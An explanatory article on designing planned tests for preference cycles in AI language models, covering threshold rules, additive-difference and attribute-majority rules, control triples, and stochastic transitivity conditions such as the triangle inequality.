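# Testing AI models for predicted preference cycles with planned attribute trade-offs

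## What is a planned preference cycle, and why look for one in an AI model?

A preference cycle is a pattern of choices in which a chooser takes X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. Johan Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* opens with an example set in 1955. An academic can have a full professorship at $5,000 (contract A), an associate professorship at $5,500 (contract B) or an assistant professorship at $6,000 (contract C). The academic prefers A to B, because A carries more prestige for only slightly less money, and prefers B to C for the same reason. But the academic prefers C to A, because the difference in pay is now $1,000. Each choice has a sensible reason, but no ranking of the three contracts is consistent with all three choices.

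A planned preference cycle is one that an experimenter predicts before asking the chooser to choose. The experimenter guesses which rule the chooser follows, works out which options should produce a cycle under that rule and in which direction, and then builds those options. The psychologist Amos Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, did this with people, using simple gambles and profiles of college applicants. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, later put Tversky's gambles to ten of Meta's Llama language models. Their study had no matched control triples, which are sets of three options that closely resemble the critical ones but for which the same rule predicts no cycle. Searches of preprint servers and the web up to early December 2026 found no other study that adds them. It is still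 an open question whether a language model cycles where a rule predicts a cycle, and only there.

### The basic terms

An *attribute* is a described feature on which options differ. The contracts have two, rank and salary. An *internal criterion* is a standard the chooser uses to judge options, and it may or may not match a described attribute. In Tversky's example, one employer judges applicants by intelligence and experience, while another judges them by competence and sociability. An experimenter writes the attributes and can vary them, but can only infer the internal criteria from what the chooser does.

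A *triple* is three options offered two at a time, which gives three choices. *Transitivity* is the condition that whoever prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z, and a preference cycle violates it. Each choice can go two ways, so a triple has eight possible outcomes. Six match a ranking of the options, and the other two are cycles, one in each direction.

People do not always answer the same question the same way, and neither do language models, which usually draw their words at random from a probability distribution. Tversky dealt with this inconsistency by defining preference through *choice probability*, which is how often a chooser takes one option over another when offered the same pair repeatedly. The chooser prefers X to Y if it takes X more than half the time. Saying that a model "prefers" something therefore describes a frequency and does not imply that the model wants anything.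 Researchers with access to a model's internals can sometimes skip the repetition. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, read the probabilities from the logits, the raw scores that a model computes for each possible next word or word fragment.

### Why a score for each option never produces a cycle

If a chooser gives every option a number and always takes the option with the higher number, its choices cannot form a cycle. If A's number is higher than B's, and B's is higher than C's, then A's is higher than C's. Conversely, Tversky points out that when the number of options is finite, transitive preferences guarantee that such a scale exists. Economists call the scale a utility function.

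Having several attributes changes nothing here, so long as the chooser boils them down to one number first. Say that one step up in rank is worth *w* dollars to the academic. Then A beats B by *w* − 500, and B beats C by *w* − 500. A's lead over C is 2*w* − 1,000, which is exactly the sum of the two smaller leads. If both of those are positive, their sum must be positive too, and no value of *w* will make the academic switch to C. The same arithmetic applies to any score *u*, however complicated, because

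u(A) − u(C) = [u(A) − u(B)] + [u(B) − u(C)].

Daniel Muñoz (2022) argues in *Sources of transitivity* that transitivity, which rules out cycles, rests on two assumptions together. The first is that an option's value stays the same whatever it is compared with. The second is that all values fall on a single scale. Much of the debate in ethics had focused on the first assumption, but Muñoz shows that cycles can arise even when every value stays fixed, if the chooser keeps several dimensions separate and combines them in some way other than adding them up. The academic seems to do this, choosing by rank when the pay gap is small and by pay when it is large.

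The money pump is the usual argument that preference cycles are a fault. The academic holds contract A but prefers C to A, B to C, and A to B, so the dean can charge $20 for each swap, from A to C, then to B, then back to A. The academic ends up with the original contract and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the same trades.

Gustafsson accepts that anyone who foresaw the whole series would stop after the first swap, so he changes the order of the offers. The academic can now pay a small sum at the start to keep contract A and end the bargaining. If the academic refuses, their later preferences will lead them to contract B, and they prefer A minus the small sum to B. So the academic, with full foresight, pays for something that was free. Buchanan and Foster raise the same worry about language models that handle other people's money, since a trading partner who found a cycle in a model's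 preferences could use it to drain the client's funds.

### One goal or several drives

Alignment researchers, who work on getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, have a further reason to care about cycles. Training adjusts a neural network until its outputs score well, but nobody writes a goal into the network directly. The trained model might behave like an agent with one goal that it applies everywhere, or it might contain several drives that each control its behavior in different circumstances. Its choices in testing are a fair guide to its choices elsewhere if it has one goal, but if it has several drives, a new situation could trigger one that rarely affected its choices in the tests.

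Decent evidence suggests that a single ranking describes much of what models choose. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, in *Utility Engineering* (2025), found that a utility function fits models' choices better as the models get larger. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports that a fitted ranking predicted on average 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting, across seven recent models and four subjects. But a single ranking could still fit well if a model had several internal criteria that agreed most of the time.

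The best-known account of the several-drives view is shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out in a 2022 forum post. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), describes human values as "shards", which are influences on decisions that past rewards have built up and that particular contexts activate. For example, when a person sees a friend smile, the brain's reward circuitry fires, and the thoughts that led to the smile (telling a joke, deciding to meet the friend) become more likely in similar settings. David Udell's overview, *Shard Theory*, extends the idea to artificial networks trained by reinforcement learning, where feedback on a system's behaviour strengthens the computations that were active at the time. On this view, a trained network ends up with many shards that conflict and bargain over what it does. Udell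 presents this as a research programme with most of its experiments still to come, and thinks it will probably fail.

Shard theory does not imply cycles. Udell expects that shards that negotiated perfectly would together act much like a single blended utility function, and preferences that follow a utility function cannot cycle. Poorer negotiation would lead to inconsistent behavior, as in a person who alternates between binge drinking and carefully avoiding the bar. A cycle could therefore be a sign of unreconciled drives, but a model without cycles might have either one drive or many reconciled ones.

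The more direct argument from cycles to several criteria comes from the theory of voting. Imagine three internal criteria that rank the same options differently:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1 | A | B | C |
| Criterion 2 | B | C | A |
| Criterion 3 | C | A | B |

Each criterion is consistent, but two of the three rank A above B, two rank B above C, and two rank C above A, so a majority vote among them produces a cycle. This is Condorcet's paradox, with criteria in place of voters. The same cycle can arise without a vote. A chooser who picks one of the three rankings at random for each choice, with equal probability, will prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each two-thirds of the time.

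Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, propose that something like this happens in language models. Models learn from text by millions of authors with incompatible values, and then from feedback by many annotators who may not share a standard, so a model might hold a collection of perspectives and answer from one or another. They mean this only as a description of behaviour, in which the model chooses *as if* from several orderings, whatever its internal mechanism. That caution seems right, because one fixed rule can also produce a cycle, as it does for the academic in the dean's office.

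### Finding a cycle and predicting one

Most work on preference cycles in AI models searches for them by collecting many choices and counting the triples of options that form a cycle. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues drew triples at random from a large set of outcomes and found cycles in fewer than 1% of them for the largest models. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) likewise scores a model by the fraction of triples that contain no cycle. These counts help judge how orderly a model's choices are overall, but they are much less useful for explaining the cycles that do occur.

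One problem is that preference cycles are too easy to explain after the fact. Chawla and colleagues give an example from dilemmas in which a runaway car must hit one of two people. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. This could be explained by saying that occupation decided the first choice, sex the second and age the third. But the same three attributes would explain the results just as well if all three choices had been reversed, so the observed cycle doesn't test the explanation.

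Chance makes this worse, because a chooser who flips a fair coin for every pair, with each pair offered once, will produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples on average. Fifty options contain 19,600 triples, so even a cycle rate of 1% would leave 196 cycles to examine, and some will look meaningful.

A search can also miss a rule that exists. The academic cycles only because the pay gaps are small between neighbouring contracts and large between the outer two. Three job offers picked at random would often lack that spacing, and the academic would then look consistent. This may have happened in the early research on people. Tversky lists seven experiments from 1953 to 1962 that tested whether people's preferences are transitive and found no significant violation. He asked whether an experimenter could produce reliable cycles, and under what conditions, rather than whether preferences are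 transitive in general. When he designed gambles to produce cycles, some people did cycle, and all the violations in that experiment ran in the direction he had predicted. Random answering should have produced about as many in the opposite direction.

A test of this kind needs a rule for where reversals should appear, as well as carefully constructed options. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took outcomes from the Mazeika study and wrote stronger and weaker versions of each, forming "ladders" of seven steps. A model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved A to B, and if it does not, its choices form a cycle. In an example from the paper's slides, the model GLM-4.5 Hybrid compared ten minutes of human happiness, at various intensities, with saving one alligator from death. The model became *less* likely to pick the happiness when it rose from mild to ordinary,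 and again at the top of the ladder. The design makes such reversals easy to recognise, and it is the nearest recent work to a planned test. But it assumes that a coherent model will have no reversals, and it includes no rule for why one should appear at those two steps and not at the others.

In a planned test, researchers predict beforehand where cycles will occur, which way they will run, and where there will be none. For example, they might guess that the academic ignores pay gaps of $500 or less and goes by rank instead. For the dean's three contracts, this guess predicts A over B, B over C and C over A, and it rules out the opposite cycle. A control triple keeps the same ranks but changes the salaries to $5,000, $5,100 and $5,200. Every gap is now small enough to ignore, so the academic should go by rank throughout and choose A over C as well. An academic with a single score for each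 contract would not cycle on either set, while one who answered at random would cycle on both, in either direction. If cycles appeared equally often in both sets, the guess about ignored pay gaps would be wrong even if every cycle ran in the predicted direction, because the control triple has no pay gap large enough to produce one.

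## How does ignoring small differences produce a cycle?

The academic in the dean's office goes by rank when the pay gap is small and by pay when it is large. This is a threshold rule, which Tversky called a *lexicographic semiorder*. The chooser first compares two options on a main attribute. If they differ by more than a set amount, the *threshold*, the chooser takes the one that is better on that attribute. Otherwise, the chooser takes the one that is better on a second attribute.

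For the academic, pay is the main attribute, rank is the second, and any threshold from $500 up to just under $1,000 gives the cycle. The example is older than Tversky's paper. It appears in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, 1955), where a department head makes the three offers to a "Mr. S."

In the term "lexicographic semiorder", "lexicographic" refers to dictionary order, in which the second letter matters only for words that share the first. Luce introduced the semiorder in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (1956). Economists had generally assumed that indifference, like preference, is transitive, so someone indifferent between X and Y, and between Y and Z, must also be indifferent between X and Z. Luce dropped this assumption because people cannot perfectly tell nearby values apart. For example, nobody can taste one extra grain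 of sugar in a cup of coffee, but adding ten thousand grains one at a time makes the coffee sweet.

Imperfect discrimination alone produces ties rather than a cycle. If X and Y seem equal on the main attribute, and so do Y and Z, but Z is noticeably better than X, the chooser has only one definite preference, for Z over X. If the second attribute then breaks the ties in favour of X over Y and Y over Z, the preferences form a cycle in which the chooser prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X.

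### Tversky's job applicants

Tversky's illustration has three job applicants, with scores written as multiples of the threshold *e*:

| Applicant | Intelligence | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2*e* | 6*e* |
| 2 | 3*e* | 4*e* |
| 3 | 4*e* | 2*e* |

The employer cares most about intelligence. Applicants 1 and 2 differ by *e* on it, which does not exceed the threshold, so the employer goes by experience and takes applicant 1. Applicants 2 and 3 also differ by *e*, so the employer takes applicant 2. But applicants 1 and 3 differ by 2*e*, which exceeds the threshold, so the employer goes by intelligence and takes applicant 3.

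Tversky's employer knows that intelligence tests are imprecise, and so reasonably treats two applicants as equally bright unless their IQ scores differ by more than three points. *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?* (Bar-Hillel and Margalit, 1988) gives an example with three applicants. The first has an IQ of 115 and seven years of experience, the second has 117 and three years, and the third has 120 and none. The employer prefers the first to the second and the second to the third because of their experience, but prefers the third to the first because their IQ scores differ by five points.

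This example produces a cycle only if the employer also ignores differences equal to the threshold, as in Tversky's definition. Bar-Hillel and Margalit have the employer ignore differences of *less than* three points. Since 117 and 120 differ by exactly three, the employer should then take the brighter applicant, and the three choices fit a ranking (120, then 115, then 117). Tversky's own table depends on the same condition, since neighbouring applicants differ by exactly *e*. Anyone building a real test would do better to keep every gap well away from the threshold.

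### Three delivery plans

A company is choosing a delivery service. The plans are invented, and the gaps between them avoid the problem. Reliability is the share of parcels that arrive on time, and the saving is relative to what the company pays now.

| Plan | Reliability | Monthly saving |
|---|---|---|
| X | 80% | $300 |
| Y | 83% | $200 |
| Z | 86% | $100 |

Suppose the chooser's main attribute is reliability and the threshold is 4 percentage points. X and Y differ by 3 points, so the chooser ignores reliability and takes X, which saves more. Y and Z also differ by 3 points, so the chooser takes Y for the same reason. X and Z differ by 6 points, which is above the threshold, so the chooser takes Z, which is more reliable. The chooser therefore prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X.

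Any threshold from 3 up to just under 6 gives the same cycle. With a threshold below 3, every choice depends on reliability and the ranking is Z, Y, X. With a threshold of 6 or more, every choice depends on the saving and the ranking is X, Y, Z. More generally, suppose reliability rises by *g* points from X to Y and by *h* points from Y to Z, while the saving falls at both steps. The threshold rule produces a cycle if the threshold is at least as large as both *g* and *h* but smaller than *g* + *h*.

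X, Y and Z are therefore a *critical triple*, a triple built so that the rule under test predicts a cycle in a stated direction, but only for choosers whose threshold falls in that range. Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, applied this idea to Tversky's five gambles, in which the chance of winning rises by 1/24 and the prize falls by 25 cents from each gamble to the next. The five gambles make ten triples. Three of these should produce cycles if the threshold lies between one and two steps of probability, five if it lies between two and three steps, and three if it lies between three and four. Even a chooser who follows the rule perfectly will therefore look consistent on at least half of the triples.

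The direction of a cycle depends on which attribute matters most. Suppose the company cares most about the saving and ignores differences of up to $150. X and Y differ by $100, so the chooser goes by reliability and takes Y, then takes Z over Y for the same reason. But X saves $200 more than Z, so the chooser takes X over Z. This cycle runs in the opposite direction on the same three plans. A prediction about X, Y and Z therefore has to specify the main attribute, and a cycle in the wrong direction counts against the prediction.

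Longer chains work the same way. Tversky describes someone buying a car whose simplest model costs $2,089. Power steering brings the price to $2,167, which seems a negligible increase. A good radio adds $47, power brakes add $64, and the buyer keeps adding accessories until the car has all of them and costs $2,593. At that point the buyer may prefer the simplest car after all, because the accessories together are not worth the extra $504. Price is the main attribute here, and the buyer ignores each increase because it is small.

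### Why a fixed price for reliability cannot do this

A fixed dollar value for each point of reliability rules out this cycle, just as a fixed dollar value for rank would stop the academic from cycling. Moving from X to Y, or from Y to Z, gains 3 points and loses $100, and moving from X to Z gains 6 points and loses $200, so every move costs about $33.33 a point.

A chooser who values a point at more than $33.33 therefore takes the more reliable plan in all three pairs, and one who values it at less takes the cheaper plan. At exactly $33.33, the chooser is indifferent among the three plans.

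A single score can value some points more than others. For example, the chooser might value the improvement from 80% to 83% at $120 and the improvement from 83% to 86% at $90. Then Y beats both X and Z, and Z beats X. No fixed price per point would put Y at the top, but the result is still a ranking rather than a cycle. The whole improvement from 80% to 86% must be worth $210, the sum of the two smaller improvements. The threshold rule breaks this requirement because it gives each 3-point difference no weight but lets a 6-point difference outweigh $200.

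### Comparing options attribute by attribute

The threshold rule belongs to a larger family. Tversky distinguishes two ways of choosing between options with several attributes. A chooser can evaluate each option as a whole and then compare the totals, or can compare the options on one attribute at a time and then add up the advantages and disadvantages. Tversky's formal version of the second approach is the *additive-difference rule*. The chooser prefers X to Y if

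φ₁(δ₁) + φ₂(δ₂) + … + φₙ(δₙ) > 0.

Here *n* is the number of attributes, and δ₁ is X's lead over Y on attribute 1, measured on the chooser's own scale for that attribute. If Y is ahead, δ₁ is negative. The function φ₁ converts the lead into an amount of advantage. Tversky requires these functions to be continuous, to increase with the lead, and to give opposite values for a lead and an equal deficit, so that φ(−δ) = −φ(δ).

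If every φ is a straight line through zero, doubling a lead doubles the advantage, and the rule gives the same choices as adding up a total for each option. The fixed price for reliability is an example. The threshold rule is the opposite extreme. Its φ for the main attribute stays at zero up to the threshold, then jumps so high that no lead on the other attribute can make up for it.

Some rules between these extremes produce cycles without ignoring any differences. Suppose the company's chooser squares the difference in reliability and divides the result by 15, then divides the difference in savings by $100. It picks the more reliable plan if the first number is larger.

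| Pair | Reliability advantage | Savings advantage | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 3² ÷ 15 = 0.6, for Y | 100 ÷ 100 = 1, for X | X |
| Y and Z | 3² ÷ 15 = 0.6, for Z | 100 ÷ 100 = 1, for Y | Y |
| X and Z | 6² ÷ 15 = 2.4, for Z | 200 ÷ 100 = 2, for X | Z |

The same cycle appears, in the same direction, even though every point of reliability and every dollar counted in every choice. Any divisor between 9 and 18 has the same effect as 15. The cycle arises because doubling the difference in reliability makes it count four times as much, while doubling the difference in savings makes it count only twice as much.

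A cycle on X, Y and Z is not evidence that the chooser ignored small differences. Ranyard and colleagues make this point about Tversky's gambles. They compare a threshold rule with a simple additive-difference rule, under which the balance between prize and probability shifts by the same amount with each step along the series. If both rules switch preference at the same point in the series, they predict cycles on exactly the same triples. In the delivery plans, each extra point of reliability costs $33.33 in savings. At that exchange rate, the squared rule switches from the cheaper plan to the more reliable one when the gap passes 5 points, and so would a chooser with a threshold of 5 points. To separate the two rules, an experimenter has to vary the savings without changing the reliability gap.

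The two rules can also predict different choice frequencies. Tversky extended the additive-difference rule so that the probability of choosing an option rises with its total advantage. Ranyard and colleagues model this with an S-shaped logistic curve, where a total of zero gives a 50% chance. Applied to the squared rule, the curve gives the cheaper plan a 60% chance of being chosen when the plans are 3 points apart, 40% at 6 points, and 8% at 9 points (an 89% reliable plan that saves nothing). The threshold version in the same study has one probability below the threshold and another above it, so 6 and 9 points would give the same percentage. Frequencies near 60% and 40% are weak evidence of a cycle, because a chooser who draws a consistent ranking at random for each choice could also produce them.

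### When the additive-difference rule is transitive

Tversky proved exactly when a chooser who follows the additive-difference rule will have transitive preferences. The answer depends on the number of attributes on which the options differ:

- With one attribute, preferences are always transitive.
- With two attributes, they are transitive if and only if φ₁(δ) = φ₂(*t*δ) for some positive number *t*, which means that the two functions have the same shape and differ only in their units.
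- With three or more attributes, they are transitive if and only if every φ is a straight line.

With only one attribute, the chooser always takes the option that is higher on it, because a positive lead gives a positive advantage whatever the shape of φ.

For two attributes, the proof uses chains of ties. If X ties with Y and Y ties with Z, transitivity requires X to tie with Z. Under the squared rule, 3 points of reliability balance $60, so a plan with 80% reliability and a $300 saving ties with one at 83% and $240. That plan in turn ties with one at 86% and $180. The first and third plans differ by 6 points and $120, but 6 points balance $240 under this rule, so the chooser prefers the 86% plan. Transitivity therefore requires one exchange rate for differences of every size, which the condition on φ₁ and φ₂ guarantees.

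The critical triple follows from the same numbers. With steps of 3 points, the squared rule produces a cycle when each step costs more than $60 and less than $120. In that range, the cheaper plan wins between neighbours, but the more reliable plan wins between the outer two. Each step between X, Y and Z costs $100, so they form a cycle under this rule.

With two attributes, curved functions don't produce a cycle if the curves match. Suppose the chooser squares both differences, so that *d* points of reliability count as *d*² and *s* dollars of savings count as (*s*/25)². The chooser picks the more reliable plan when *d*² is larger than (*s*/25)², which is exactly when *d* is larger than *s*/25. The squares have no effect on the choices, and the chooser behaves as if each point were worth $25.

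This escape disappears with a third attribute, because one large lead may now have to balance two smaller ones. Transitivity then requires the advantage of a combined lead to equal the sum of the separate advantages, so that φ(α + β) = φ(α) + φ(β), and among continuous functions only straight lines satisfy this. A constructed example shows how matching curves fail:

| Option | Attribute 1 | Attribute 2 | Attribute 3 |
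|---|---|---|---|
| F | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| G | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| H | 3 | 0 | 6 |

The chooser squares each lead and deficit, then subtracts the squared deficits from the squared leads. F against G and G against H both give 25 − 9 − 9 = 7, so F beats G and G beats H. H against F gives 36 − 4 − 4 = 28, so H beats F. These choices form a cycle even though the chooser treats all three attributes the same way. Adding up the scores would instead give F 7, G 8 and H 9, which ranks them H, G, F.

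Tversky concludes that if a chooser follows the additive-difference rule on three or more attributes and even one φ is curved, there must be a cycle among the options formed by all possible combinations of attribute values. A particular list of options might still contain no cycle. Tversky adds that finding the cycles without knowing the shape of the functions "might be very difficult indeed", so it makes sense to start from a specific guess about the rule.

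### Counting attributes instead of measuring them

A chooser can also produce a cycle by paying no attention to the size of any difference. Under the *attribute-majority rule*, the chooser takes whichever option is better on more attributes. May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, argued that people who judge options by several criteria can be expected to have circular preferences. His example, which Bar-Hillel and Margalit reproduce, has three hypothetical marriage partners. Their ranks, with 1 as the best, are:

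| Partner | Intelligence | Wealth | Looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 2 |

As in Condorcet's paradox, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each time on two of the three attributes. In *Making sense of intransitivity, incompleteness and discontinuity of preferences*, Nurmi gives an example of the same pattern with three universities compared on research, teaching and outside impact. Nurmi thinks majority rule is a natural choice when the criteria matter about equally.

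Requiring a larger majority does not remove the problem. With twelve options and suitably rotated ranks, each option can beat the next on eleven of twelve equally important attributes, and the last can beat the first in the same way. Bar-Hillel and Margalit imagine comparing two options on twelve such attributes, where one is better on eleven. It is very tempting to conclude that this option is better overall, and drawing that conclusion for each of these pairs produces a cycle.

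Bar-Hillel and Margalit classify the attribute-majority rule as another case of the additive-difference rule, one in which any lead counts as one point, however large. Tversky's theorem doesn't strictly cover it, because the score jumps at zero instead of changing continuously. Unlike the threshold rule, it doesn't depend on how large the gaps are. If an experimenter made every gap in May's example ten times larger, a chooser who only counts attributes would still prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

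Counting attributes and squaring differences lead to opposite cycles among options F, G and H. G beats F on two of the three attributes, H beats G on two, and F beats H on two. Squaring the differences reverses all three choices, because one large lead outweighs two smaller deficits. The direction of a chooser's cycle on a well-chosen triple can therefore be evidence for one explanation over another.

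Incomplete descriptions can also produce a cycle. Bar-Hillel and Margalit cite an experiment by Slovic and MacPhillamy, whose participants compared options described on only two of three attributes and gave more weight to the attribute described for both. For example, three students might compete for a scholarship. The first has an A in English and a B in maths, the second has a B in English and an A in history, and the third has an A in maths and a B in history. If the shared subject decides each choice, the first beats the second on English, the second beats the third on history, and the third beats the first on maths. An experimenter testing a threshold should therefore describe every option on the same attributes.

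### Why anyone would choose this way

Tversky gives several reasons for comparing options attribute by attribute. It is easier to subtract one IQ score from another than to work out how much intelligence makes up for a lack of emotional stability. With ten attributes, scoring two options separately takes twenty conversions onto a common scale, while comparing them attribute by attribute takes ten conversions and ten simple subtractions. The comparison also makes it obvious when one option is slightly better on every attribute, and it lets the chooser ignore differences that roughly cancel. Someone choosing between two houses might decide that the differences in style and location balance out, and then ask only whether the larger house is worth the extra money.

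Tversky also expects the layout of the options to affect how people compare them. People are more likely to add up a total for each option if they see one complete option after another, and more likely to compare attribute by attribute if they see both options' values on one attribute before moving to the next. He compares this to a political campaign, in which candidates can each present a whole programme or debate one issue at a time.

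Researchers disagree about whether the resulting cycles are irrational. Davidson and colleagues argue that a choice is rational only if the chooser prefers no other option to it. Mr. S. cannot make such a choice, because for each of the three jobs there is another that he prefers. Tversky is more sympathetic to the threshold rule, which he sees as an approximation that works well in ordinary life, where, unlike in his experiments, nobody has arranged the options to exploit it. Bar-Hillel and Margalit also think that removing a cycle is sometimes worse than living with it. Baumann (2022), in *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, goes further and argues that some cycles are rational, because people can reasonably value differences nonlinearly.

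The objection from Davidson and colleagues seems strongest when all three jobs are available at once, since a chooser who only ever sees two options can always take the preferred one. But researchers can use cycles as a test without settling this dispute, because a cycle can be evidence of how a chooser compares options whether or not the method is a good one.

### Which triples produce cycles under each rule

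In this table, "the cycle" is X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X.

| Rule | Prediction for plans X, Y and Z | Triples that produce a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed dollar value per point of reliability | The same verdict in all three pairs | None |
| Threshold rule: reliability first, ignoring up to 4 points | The cycle | Two neighbouring gaps on the main attribute within the threshold and an outer gap above it, with the second attribute running the other way |
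| Threshold rule: savings first, ignoring up to $150 | The opposite cycle | The same spacing, with savings as the main attribute |
| Additive-difference rule: reliability squared over 15, savings over $100 | The cycle | With equal steps of 3 points, a loss of between $60 and $120 in savings at each step |
| Attribute-majority rule | No prediction, because each plan is better on one attribute | Three attributes with ranks 1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 3-1-2, at any spacing |

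## How can a cycle be told apart from inconsistent answering?

Three pairwise choices among three options can turn out eight ways, and only one is the cycle the experimenter predicted, so coin flips would produce it one time in eight. *Female mate choice in convict cichlids is transitive*, a study of fish, tests whether the females' choices fit a ranking more often than the six times in eight expected from coin flips.

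Ruling out coin-flipping is not enough, because a chooser with a firm ranking also produces cycles if it sometimes slips. Suppose a chooser looks only at the savings on the three delivery plans and ranks them X, Y, Z, but gives the wrong answer 10% of the time on each pair. A single slip, on X against Z, produces the cycle that the threshold rule predicts: X over Y, Y over Z, Z over X. The probability of this is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 8.1%. The opposite cycle takes two slips and has a probability of 0.9%. Nine in ten cycles therefore run in the predicted direction, even though this chooser has no threshold and ignores reliability. Birnbaum (2021), in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, warns that some researchers have taken a lopsided count like this as evidence of real cycles.

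The frequency of each choice is more informative than the number of cycles. The chooser who looks only at savings takes Z over X 10% of the time, while one who follows the threshold rule with the same error rate takes Z 90% of the time. To use these frequencies, an experimenter needs to know which ones a chooser with consistent rankings could produce.

### Three conditions on choice probabilities

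Write P(X over Y) for the choice probability of X against Y. Researchers have turned transitivity into several conditions on these probabilities, each of which has to hold however one assigns the letters to the options:

- *Weak stochastic transitivity*: if P(X over Y) and P(Y over Z) are both at least 1/2, then P(X over Z) is at least 1/2.
- *Strong stochastic transitivity*: under the same circumstances, P(X over Z) is at least as large as the larger of the other two.
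- The *triangle inequality*: P(X over Y) + P(Y over Z) − P(X over Z) is at most 1.

Tversky used the weak condition, which depends only on which option in each pair is chosen more often. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, object that it treats choosing X over Y 50.0001% of the time the same as choosing X every time.

The strong condition follows from an account of inconsistent answering in which each option has a fixed score, the chooser adds fresh random noise to both scores, and the option with the higher total wins. X's lead over Z is then its lead over Y plus Y's lead over Z, so X should beat Z at least as reliably as it beats Y. Chawla and colleagues test language models against this account by measuring how far, on average, P(X over Z) falls below what the strong condition requires.

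But a shortfall is not necessarily a cycle. In Birnbaum's example, someone torn between a trip to Paris and a trip to Rome picks each half of the time. This person always takes Rome plus $1 over Rome, but is still torn between Rome plus $1 and Paris. The strong condition would require them to choose Rome plus $1 over Paris every time. Failing it is evidence against fixed scores with simple noise, which is a much weaker finding than a preference cycle.

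### A chooser with several rankings

Regenwetter and colleagues describe a student, Jim, who offers his advisor a choice of two meeting places three times a week. The places are the alumni center (A), the business library (B) and the coffee shop (C). She always picks the nearer one, and she teaches in a different building on each of the three days, so her rankings are ABC on Mondays, BCA on Wednesdays and CAB on Fridays, the same three as in Condorcet's paradox. Overall, she chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. These frequencies violate weak stochastic transitivity, and Jim doubts that she is rational, although her ranking on each day is transitive.

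Her choices, like those of a chooser who draws a ranking at random each time, come from a *mixture of orderings*. Such a chooser can violate weak stochastic transitivity, as the advisor does, but can never violate the triangle inequality. The reason is that any ranking agrees with at most two of the three steps in a cycle. A ranking that agreed with all three would itself be a cycle. Averaged over all the rankings in the mixture, then,

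P(X over Y) + P(Y over Z) + P(Z over X) ≤ 2.

In a forced choice, P(Z over X) is 1 − P(X over Z), so this is the triangle inequality in another form. Dividing by three gives a test. If the chooser follows the steps of a cycle more than two-thirds of the time on average, no mixture of orderings can explain it. The advisor is exactly at the limit, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1.

Conversely, Regenwetter and colleagues note that with up to five options, if every triple satisfies the inequality, some mixture reproduces the probabilities exactly. So if a triple's average is two-thirds or less in both directions, a mixture could account for that triple.

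If a chooser applies the threshold rule to the delivery plans and makes errors 10% of the time, P(X over Y) and P(Y over Z) are 0.9, and P(X over Z) is 0.1. The triangle sum is 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.1 = 1.7, which is above 1, and the weak condition fails too. More errors would make this chooser harder to tell apart from Jim's advisor. At an error rate of one-third, both take each step of the cycle two-thirds of the time.

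| Chooser | P(X over Y) | P(Y over Z) | P(X over Z) | Strong | Weak | Triangle sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Holds | Holds | 0.5 |
| Ranking X, Y, Z with 10% errors | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | Holds | Holds | 0.9 |
| Equal mixture (Jim's advisor) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 | Fails | Fails | 1 |
| Another student's advisor | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | Fails | Holds | 1.1 |
| Threshold rule with 10% errors | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | Fails | Fails | 1.7 |

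The other advisor in the table, also from Regenwetter and colleagues, makes choices that look orderly. But if he is nearer to X than Y 90% of the time, and nearer to Y than Z 90% of the time, both must be true at least 80% of the time. He should therefore choose X over Z at least 80% of the time, but he does so only 70% of the time.

### Errors and changes of mind

Errors could explain the second advisor's answers without a cycle. Birnbaum uses the same numbers to describe someone with a single ranking, X, Y, Z, who makes errors 10% of the time on two of the pairs and 30% of the time on the third. The triangle inequality fails because the third pair is harder. The two-thirds limit applies to mixtures without errors.

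However, errors have to be very large to explain a strong cycle. Every ranking disagrees with at least one step of the cycle, and someone holding that ranking takes that step only by mistake. If the error rate never exceeds 10%, the three steps are chosen on average at most (100% + 100% + 10%) ÷ 3, or 70%, of the time. The threshold chooser's average is 90%, which errors of that size cannot explain.

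Checking both the weak condition and the triangle inequality, as Morrison recommended in 1963, gives further protection against mistaking inconsistent answering for a cycle. One fixed ranking with error rates below 50% cannot violate the weak condition, and a mixture of rankings without errors cannot violate the triangle inequality. If a chooser both mixes rankings and makes errors, the three steps of a cycle can't each have a probability above 50% and also average more than two-thirds, provided each pair has a single error rate below 50%. Such errors pull every probability towards 50%, so they can only lower the average when all three probabilities are above 50%.

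Passing both tests does not rule out cyclic preferences. Birnbaum imagines a person who holds the cycle a third of the time, the opposite cycle a third of the time, and the ranking X, Y, Z the rest of the time. The two cycles cancel out, so P(X over Y), P(Y over Z) and P(X over Z) are each 2/3. All three conditions hold, even though this person's preferences are cyclic two-thirds of the time.

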